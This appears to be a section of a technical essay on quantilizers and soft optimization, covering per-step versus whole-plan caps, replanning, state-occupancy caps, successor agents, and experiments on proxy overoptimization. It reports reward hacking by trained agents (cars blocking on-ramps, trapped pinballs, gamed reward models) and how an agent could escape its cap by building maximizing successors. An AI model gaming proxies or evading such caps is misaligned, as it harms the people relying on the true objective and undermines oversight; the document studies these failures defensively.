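An agent that acts many times can quantilize each step separately, or it can rank whole courses of action and draw one. If harm can come from how the steps combine, drawing a whole course gives the better guarantee, provided the agent then carries it out. Quantilizing each step gives the better guarantee if hidden harms simply add up from step to step.

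### Two games

Suppose an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and receives their sum. Under γ, the two numbers are uniform and independent. The agent is a quantilizer with q = 1/8.

If it quantilizes each game separately, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1, for an average total of 1.875. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from the top eighth of pairs ranked by total, which are those that add up to at least 1.5, for an average total of 1.667.

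The per-step rule scores higher because it departs further from γ. It always names two numbers above 0.875, which someone following γ does only one time in 64. If all the hidden cost comes from those pairs, the per-step rule's expected cost is 64 times that of γ, while the pair rule's is at most 8 times.

For a fair comparison, both rules should have the same cap.

| Rule | Average total | Largest possible rise in hidden cost |
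|---|---|---|
| Each game, q = 1/8 | 1.875 | 64-fold |
| The pair, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64-fold |
| The pair, q = 1/8 | 1.667 | 8-fold |
| Each game, q = 0.354 | 1.646 | 8-fold |

To stay within an 8-fold cap, the per-step rule has to use q = 1/√8, or about 0.354, in each game. Its total then averages 1.646, which is 0.02 less than the pair rule's. The per-step rule accepts two numbers of 0.65, which total 1.3, but rejects 1 and 0.6, which total 1.6. The pair rule does the reverse. Its higher average follows from applying the earlier optimality result to pairs.

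The pair rule therefore dominates the per-step rule on average score and guaranteed value. The per-step rule's guarantee is 0.02 lower for any k. The per-step rule could still do better under particular cost functions, for example if the only harmful pairs were those like 1 and 0.55, which only the pair rule can pick.

### How caps compound

If an agent quantilizes n independent steps with the same q, it can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^n times as likely as under γ. With ten steps and q = 0.1, that factor is ten billion. Suppose some harm occurs exactly when all ten actions come from the top tenth. People choosing according to γ would cause it once in ten billion attempts on average, while the agent would cause it every time.

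A per-step quantilizer has to use q = 0.794 to keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, so it rejects only about the worst fifth of actions at each step. With the usual 100 actions per step, it averages 608 points over the ten steps, compared with 505 for imitation. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of whole sequences averages about 665 with the same overall factor.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps with an overall cap of 10, the whole-sequence quantilizer gains about 1,600 points over imitation, while the per-step quantilizer gains about 115. But 1,600 points is only 1.6 per step, so an agent with a fixed cap on a long course of action still behaves much as people do.

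That is a serious limitation for a designer who wants something people rarely achieve. If people working normally would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole courses of action would find one at most once in 100,000. A per-step quantilizer might find one far more often, because a long chain of fairly good steps can add up to a course of action people almost never take. But the designer then has no guarantee about what else that course of action might do.

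### When hidden costs add up

The per-step rule has a much better guarantee if the hidden cost is additive, meaning that each action has its own cost, whatever the agent does at other steps. Let cᵢ be the hidden cost at step i. Each action is at most 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the expected cost at each step is at most 1/q times γ's. Adding up the steps gives

total expected cost ≤ (1/q) · Σ (average of cᵢ under γ)

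The factor stays at 1/q however many steps there are. In the two games, the per-step rule with q = 1/8 now raises hidden cost at most 8-fold and averages 1.875.

The pair rule is now worse than quantilizing each game with q = 1/4. It makes no single number more than four times as likely as γ does, so it can raise an additive cost at most fourfold. Quantilizing each game has the same limit but averages 1.75, compared with 1.667 for the pair rule.

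The next table compares the rules over ten steps with 100 actions each.

| Rule | Average total | Largest rise in cost if harm can depend on the whole sequence | Largest rise if costs are additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 505 | none | none |
| Each step, q = 0.794 | 608 | 10-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Whole sequence, q = 0.1 | 665 | 10-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Two blocks of five steps, q = 0.1 | 730 | 100-fold | 2.8-fold |
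| Each step, q = 0.1 | 955 | ten-billion-fold | 10-fold |

A designer who thinks that harm can build up over five steps, but not from one five-step block to the next, could quantilize each block as a whole. The overall factor would then be 10 instead of 100.

Assuming additive costs is dangerous because all the harm may lie in a pattern across steps. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two harmless options, and γ picks each option half the time. Another system records the choices and later acts on the record, and one sequence would make it do something disastrous. No choice can be more than twice as likely as under γ, so a designer who assumed additive costs would conclude that the agent is at most twice as harmful as γ. Yet the agent could produce the disastrous sequence every time, while the probability of producing it under γ is about one in 10^30.

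An agent that scores each choice separately has no reason to aim for such a sequence, so quantilizing each step may usually be safe. But this argument depends on how the agent scores its actions, and the cap itself does not rule out the sequence. A designer who relies on additivity should therefore be able to explain why nothing in the environment responds to combinations of the agent's actions.

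### Keeping to the plan

The pair rule also makes the agent's second choice depend on its first, even though the two games are unrelated. If the first number is 1, the second can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, but if the first is 0.6, the second has to be between 0.9 and 1.

Suppose the agent draws a pair, plays the first number, and then treats the second game as a new problem. If it quantilizes that game with q = 1/8, it draws a number between 0.875 and 1, whatever the first number was. This departs from its plan, so the agent is dynamically inconsistent.

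It can handle the conflict in several ways.

| Approach | Average total | Largest possible rise in hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a pair and carry it out | 1.667 | 8-fold |
| Draw a pair, then quantilize the second game afresh | 1.771 | 32-fold |
| Foresee the fresh draw and keep to the 8-fold cap | 1.438 | 8-fold |

Replanning breaks the cap. The plan already made some first numbers four times as likely as γ does, and the fresh draw multiplies this by 8, so some pairs become 32 times as likely as under γ. The higher average doesn't make up for this, because a quantilizer that planned the pair with a 32-fold cap from the start would average 1.833.

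An agent that foresees its fresh draw knows that it will use up the whole factor of 8 in the second game, so it has to imitate γ in the first. This lowers its average total by 0.23 compared with the agent that keeps to its plan.

Committing to the plan also has a drawback. After a first number of 1, the committed agent's second number averages 0.75, while a fresh draw would average 0.94. The agent accepts this loss of 0.19 points, even though the first game is already over, because the guarantee covers the two games together. It faces a similar temptation to redraw within a single choice, when the action it has drawn has a poor worst case.

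The committed agent can keep track of how much of its cap it has used instead of remembering a list of pairs. The plan makes a first number near 1 four times as likely as γ does, which leaves a factor of 2, so the agent draws its second number from the top half. It makes a first number near 0.6 only 0.8 times as likely as γ does, which leaves a factor of 10, so the agent draws from the top tenth. In effect, the agent quantilizes each step with a q that depends on what it has already done. If an operator restarted the agent between games and erased this record, it would become the agent that replans.

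A related rule has the same problem. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies agents that maximize a quantile of their results, such as the median, instead of sampling from a top fraction. For these agents, a plan that is optimal at the start may stop being optimal partway through. Suppose a game ends at once with a payout of 0 in 40% of cases. Otherwise the agent chooses between a certain 5 and a 60% chance of 10. At the start, planning to take the certain 5 has a median of 5, while planning to gamble has a median of 0, because the gamble pays 10 only 36% of the time. Once the game has continued, the gamble has a median of 10, so the agent prefers to switch. The paper refers to McClennen's work for ways to handle such rules.

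An agent that commits to a whole course of action at the start would perform badly if it ignored what it learned later, so its plan has to specify how it will react to each possible observation. *Embedded Agency* explains that choosing reactions in advance removes dynamic inconsistency but greatly enlarges the set of options. With 100 actions and ten possible observations, there are 100^10 ways to assign an action to each observation, and the agent has to compare them before it has observed anything. For most real tasks, it could only approximate such a plan.

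### A cap on the states an agent reaches

A designer can also cap how often the agent reaches each situation, a middle option between capping single actions and capping whole histories. The natural setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent's reward depends on the state, and later rewards count for less.

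The occupancy measure of a policy, d_π(s), is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later times discounted in the same way as later rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues use a version that also records the action taken, and point out that a policy's total reward, suitably scaled, equals its average reward under its occupancy measure.

Suppose each state has a hidden cost that is never negative, and these costs average at most k under a base policy γ. By the same reasoning as for a single choice, a policy guarantees

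Σ d_π(s) · U(s) − k · max d_π(s)/d_γ(s)

where U(s) is the proxy reward in state s and the maximum is over all states. The cap now limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than the base policy does.

A simple walk shows how a cap on states differs from a cap on actions. Suppose that under γ people step left or right with equal probability, and that steps to the right score higher. A 0.5-quantilizer that treats each step separately always goes right. Each action is at most twice as likely as under γ, but after ten steps the agent is always ten places to the right, where people end up in only one of every 1,024 walks. With a cap of 2 on states, the agent could end up there in at most one of every 512 walks.

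If the agent could split its time between states in any proportions, the best policy would divide that time among the top fraction of states, like an ordinary quantilizer. Usually it can't, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. The best policy is then the feasible one with the highest guarantee, and its division of time may not match any top fraction of states.

Finding that policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization. Let d(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, and let m be the largest ratio in the formula. The agent maximizes the average reward minus k · m, subject to constraints on the time spent in each state. This time must be consistent with the transition probabilities, and it can't exceed m times the base policy's time there. The objective and constraints are linear in d and m, so this is a linear program, which a computer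 can solve in polynomial time. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total time in s.

When later rewards shrink by the same factor at each step, at least one best policy is stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This is because any policy can be made stationary by averaging its choices in each state over all its visits to that state. The averaged policy spends the same share of time in each state as the original policy, so it has the same guarantee.

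Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, though, the best stationary policy may have to randomize. Suppose an agent repeatedly leaves a central state, which has no reward or cost, visits one of 100 states worth 1 to 100, and returns. The base policy visits the 100 states equally often, and its hidden costs average at most 1 per visit. The best stationary policy picks one of the top 14 states at random each time, which guarantees 86.36 per visit. A deterministic policy that looked only at the current state would go from the center to the same place every time. An agent with a memory could avoid this without randomizing, by visiting the 14 states in rotation. Because costs add up over many visits, this gives nearly the same guarantee if later rewards count almost as much as early ones.

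A stationary policy doesn't remove the problem of replanning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the same policy is optimal from every starting state. Here the worst hidden cost depends on the starting state, because the starting state affects how much time the base policy spends in each state. An agent that solved the problem again from its current state could therefore get a different policy and lose the original guarantee.

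The cap protects only against patterns that the states record. If the state included the agent's whole history, the harm could depend on any sequence of actions, and the cap would again apply to whole courses of action. If the state left out some record that another machine was keeping, the agent could still cause harm through that record. A cap on states restricts useful new behavior along with harmful behavior. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes this tension in methods that keep an agent close to a trusted reference policy.

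### Choosing one state and staying there

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a simpler agent that makes only one random draw. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and in some states the observed reward differs from the true one, for example because a shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there.

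The threshold involves a trade-off. A high one means a good reward if the state is sound, but it leaves fewer states to choose from, so a corrupt one is more likely to be the pick. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, with at most a tenth of states worth less than 0.1, at most half worth less than 0.5, and so on. If at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √f, and the agent's average true reward is at least

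(1 − √f)²

Suppose two of 2,000 states are corrupt, so f = 0.001. The threshold is 0.968, and at least 63 states pass it, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the average true reward is at least 0.94. In the worst case, an agent that maximizes observed reward may get almost nothing. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence may also get almost nothing in the worst case, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt and usually settles on one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues add that randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were placed at random.

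An agent that draws a state once and keeps returning to it runs a different kind of risk from one that draws again on every visit. In the example with a central state, suppose the state worth 100 has a hidden cost of 100. Both agents then have an expected value of 86.36 per visit. Over a long run, the agent that redraws will average close to that, but the agent that draws once has a 1 in 14 chance of getting nothing on every visit. The guarantee is the same for both agents because it concerns only averages.

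The single draw works because the agent can collect a high reward without moving. Where it can't, the obvious extension is to sample from high-scoring policies instead of high-scoring states. Everitt and colleagues explain that this may fail when many routes lead to one corrupt state, because most of the high-scoring policies may then get their reward from that state, and sampling among them only varies the route. A uniform γ over policies gives the corrupt state more weight for every extra route, just as the supplier gains weight by submitting the same bid under many names.

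Their solution is to make the policies rely on different states. For each policy, the agent calculates each state's contribution by multiplying the share of time spent there by the observed reward. It then looks for separate groups of states, each able to support a high-scoring policy alone, and chooses each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its group. This favors policies that draw reward from many states, since a few corrupt states would do them less damage. Everitt and colleagues regard this agent as a theoretical construction because it has to evaluate every stationary policy. The bound may also be weak where the agent spends much of its time traveling between rewarding states.

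They also show why it matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. In one example, one action leads to a sound state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, softmax choice with a uniform γ takes the good action at most 1% of the time. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states, so it goes to the sound state half the time.

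### Successors

An agent that acts over a long period may also modify itself or build other agents. *Embedded Agency* objects that quantilization doesn't seem likely to "tile," meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or to build successors that quantilize. On this view, an agent's future self is part of the environment that its present choices affect. When the agent replans in the second game, it is in effect a successor with no record of the first.

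A maximizer has a reason to preserve its goal, since a successor with the same utility function will usually score best by that function. Opryshko and colleagues apply this idea to learning. Their agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from a new experience and how it would behave if it didn't. It learns from the experience only if, by its current value estimates, it rates the first future at least as highly as the second. This test preserves the agent's values but not its decision rule. Using its scores for the 100 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give a maximizing successor 100 and a successor that copies its own rule only 95.5.

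Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, an agent that adopted the guarantee as its goal would have a reason to pass on the rule, as long as its successor would know no more than it does about the hidden costs. With k = 1, it would rather be succeeded by a 0.14-quantilizer than by a maximizer.

MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very improbable under γ. This reply holds better for quantilizing whole courses of action than for quantilizing single steps. Suppose building a successor takes ten steps, and people take each one independently a tenth of the time, so they complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole courses of action completes them at most once in a billion attempts, but a per-step quantilizer might complete them every time without taking a step that looks unusual. The reply also fails if delegation is common.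 If people hand such problems to an optimizing program 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so half the time.

Even a successor that quantilizes may not preserve the guarantee. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer builds another 0.1-quantilizer and gives it the first agent's behavior as its base distribution. The first agent draws from actions 91 to 100, so the second, which draws from the top tenth of those, always picks action 100. The cap has risen from 10 to 100, and the successor is a maximizer. To keep the guarantee, every successor would have to use the original γ and share a single cap with its predecessors. The designer therefore has to apply the cap to everything the agent causes, including the actions of any system it builds, because quantilizing gives the agent no incentive to do so.

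## What experiments show about maximizing and soft-optimizing a proxy

When researchers optimize a proxy and measure true value separately, hard optimization often produces a policy with lower true value than the one it started from, and a more restrained policy usually does better. In several tests, stopping early, drawing fewer candidates or penalizing unfamiliar answers also prevented much of the decline, so the restraint doesn't have to come from randomizing.

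### Quantilizers in three control tasks

Carey tested quantilizers directly in 2019, using three tasks in which the agent sees only a proxy for the true score. In the first, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, and the true score falls by 1 at every step. The proxy rewards the car for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward at the ankle. The third is the earlier pinball task, where the true score penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers.

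Human players supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizer in each task. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

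Quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee only in pinball, the one task where the proxy can't understate the true score. Yet lowering q there didn't reliably raise even the proxy score. The cause may be a lack of data. At q = 0.01, a network has about four pinball games to imitate, compared with 38 demonstrations in the robot task. The pinball result is therefore weak evidence against quantilizing itself.

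The robot's success is also weak evidence for randomizing. Human players who leaned further forward tended to hop better, so the top demonstrations were better by both measures. And at each step, the robot moved each joint by the average of its networks' predictions instead of drawing a movement at random. The players could only push a joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, so averaging could produce movements that no player had made, which the density-ratio cap forbids.

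### Where the true score peaks

Later experiments mostly use language models. Because human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on this model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers and served as proxies.

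Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The true score, measured from the original policy's average, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-N sampling: d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (A − B · log d)

The constants A and B depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at d = A/B. Since the KL divergence is d², reaching that level again takes four times as much KL as reaching the peak. If the peak came at 5 nats (about 400 candidates), the true score would return to its starting level at 20 nats (about 1.3 billion candidates). The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula after tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

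Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so KL is a poor way to compare how strongly methods optimize. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

In these tests, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that reinforcement learning achieved at a given KL divergence, but it didn't measurably raise the true score. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. This finding may be sensitive to the training settings, according to the paper.

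*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true score. But a quadratic in d, the form that describes best-of-N, fits about as well, so these data don't distinguish between the two formulas.

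Neither paper gives a simple rule for how the safe amount of optimization grows with the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their judge has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them up to 300,000 comparisons. Over the original policy, the gain in true score was roughly proportional to

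√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. This rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, both for best-of-N and for a policy that tilts its probabilities toward high scores.

Extra data helps little because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If K isn't the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If 300,000 comparisons covered 1,000 unrelated prompts equally, p would be 1/1,000 and K would be roughly 5.7 nats.

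Counting comparisons is much easier than estimating k, so the rule is a practical way to decide how soft an agent should be. However, it comes from a model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed. Disastrous answers are extremely rare under those assumptions, so the model doesn't cover the case a designer may fear, in which they are more common.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

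Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five tasks. In a traffic simulator, an agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is short commutes. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the diabetes task, it gives insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants in a small grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The fifth task trains a language model on a small reward model and uses a larger one for the true score.

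The penalty could apply to the agent's choice of actions alone or to its occupancy measure, which also covers the situations the agent reaches. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximizer | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
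|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

The maximizer did worse than the base policy in every task. In the traffic task, it raised the average speed by having cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

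Whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered more than whether it was KL or chi-squared. Penalties on actions brought no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. The occupancy penalty in the table closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the diabetes task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. This fits the earlier argument that small changes to single actions can add up to a very different result. Chi-squared usually did somewhat better than KL, but the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states the agent reached.

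These figures make the penalties look a little better than they should, because each comes from the best penalty strength tried, and a designer who can't measure the true reward might choose a worse one. The table also leaves out maximizers that stopped training early, although early stopping did as well as a KL penalty in the 2022 language-model tests. Medians can also hide failures. One KL penalty in the traffic experiment had a respectable median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone very badly.

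Even the agents trained on the true reward aren't a reliable upper limit, since the penalized agent beat one of them at watering tomatoes. For the language model, the "true" reward came from a larger model that was itself only a better proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on that reward because they found that hard optimization could exploit it too.

Language-model agents can also game proxies in tasks of this kind. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same family of grids as the tomato task and attributes the problem to optimizing proxies with capable models rather than to particular training choices.

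### Randomizing among sampled answers

A designer can also restrain a language model when it answers, without retraining it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with a sampler based on a chi-squared penalty. The sampler never picks an answer that scores below a cut-off. It picks each answer above the cut-off with probability proportional to the answer's probability under γ multiplied by how far its score exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80 on the 100 actions, it would take action 100 with probability 9.5% and average 93.7. Liu and colleagues' best policy has the same shape.

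The tests used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general exam (MMLU). The true value was whether the final answer was correct, so the tests needed no second reward model. The researchers generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and drew repeated subsamples. The next table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for the sampler and then for best-of-8,192.

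| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The sampler was ahead in eight of the 12 comparisons, while best-of-N was slightly ahead on all three tests with the Llama reward model. The reported margins of error overlap in every comparison except the first, so the softer method clearly helped with the weakest proxy on one test but made little reliable difference elsewhere.

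Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because answers were graded only as right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect the sampler to have a larger advantage where the quality of a whole proof counts, which is reasonable, but they leave testing this to future work. The comparison favors the sampler, because they tuned its penalty but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which might have done better with fewer candidates.

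Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues did tune N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They studied ordinary best-of-N, soft best-of-N (which makes a softmax choice among the candidates) and a method they call best-of-Poisson, which takes the best of a random number of candidates. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates softmax choice over all possible answers.

In their first test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned soft best-of-N had a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. Best-of-N always takes the candidate with the highest proxy score, so it picks a misleading answer whenever the candidates include one. The chance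 of that is 40% with ten candidates and 92% with 50.

A designer who knew that the proxy went wrong in the top 5% could take the best answer outside that range, as in the case where only actions 95 to 100 are suspect. Tuning the softness requires a sample of true scores, and the same sample might also show where the proxy fails.

The second test used trained proxies, so the researchers didn't decide where the errors would be. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs 25% of the labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model supplied the true scores.

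Where the true score rose and then fell, a well-chosen degree of softness reached the peak and avoided the decline. Choosing a smaller N did the same for ordinary best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Where the proxy was at odds with the true score throughout, not optimizing worked best. The main benefit came from knowing when to stop, and Khalaf and colleagues needed the true scores to determine this, at least for a one-time calibration.

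### Marking down unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a method that corrects each answer's score and then picks the answer with the highest corrected score. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If it reproduces them badly for a new answer, that answer is probably unfamiliar, so the method subtracts the size of the error from the answer's score.

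The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the true value was again whether the answer was correct. The network was trained only on GSM8K. The next table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
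| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the corrected score beat the reward model even at the reward model's best N, so stopping sooner doesn't explain the whole gain. The paper also claims a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares the corrected score's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. With N = 512 for both, the improvement is 13.4%, or 9.6 percentage points.

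The last column is stronger evidence against optimizing the proxy, because the best rule on the two harder tests ignored the reward model and took the most familiar-looking answer. Using a reward model that brings accuracy down to 1.7% is worse than ignoring it at that N, and no moderate correction fully fixed the problem.

The correction also depends on the network's training target and size. Training it to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own lowered accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. A larger network reproduced the features more accurately but gave slightly worse results, because it was also accurate on unfamiliar answers and so failed to flag them.

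Part of the gain may come from format. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers under the reward model was wordy, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty for unfamiliarity moved it to 996th place. This helped here, but unfamiliar answers aren't always bad.

The paper calls Huang and colleagues' sampler too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them incorrectly. Its main results don't include that sampler, so they don't show which method is better. They show that a designer with some evidence about where the proxy is unreliable can improve on plain best-of-N without making the final choice random. Shrinkage helps in much the same way when some scores are less reliable than others.

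### What a higher average can settle

Laidlaw and colleagues found five cases where agents trained to maximize a proxy did worse than imitation. If maximizing a proxy does worse in even one case, it can't dominate imitation across a set of true values that includes that case. But the trained agents may not have found the proxy's actual maximum, so the results don't strictly show that maximizing it does worse.

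Showing that a soft optimizer is admissible is much harder, because it requires comparing the agent with every available policy under every true value in the set. Each experiment compares only a handful of policies under one true value. On the 100 actions, the maximizer would do better in a test with no hidden costs and the 0.14-quantilizer would do better in one with a large hidden cost on action 100, but a designer couldn't learn from either test which case to expect.

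These experiments also don't estimate how often maximizers fail in general, because researchers often chose tasks where they expected failure. Carey picked pinball because players already knew the bumper trick, and the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks came from earlier work on reward hacking. Comparing a soft optimizer with imitation, or with a maximizer that stops at the right point, is therefore more informative than comparing it with a maximizer that runs to the end.

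Average scores are also a poor test of a guarantee against rare harm. If a quantilizer causes some disaster once in 100,000 decisions, an experimenter would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The experimenter can more easily check the density-ratio cap directly, by comparing the agent's probabilities with those of γ, which requires no true scores. But the designer would still need a separate reason to believe that k is small.
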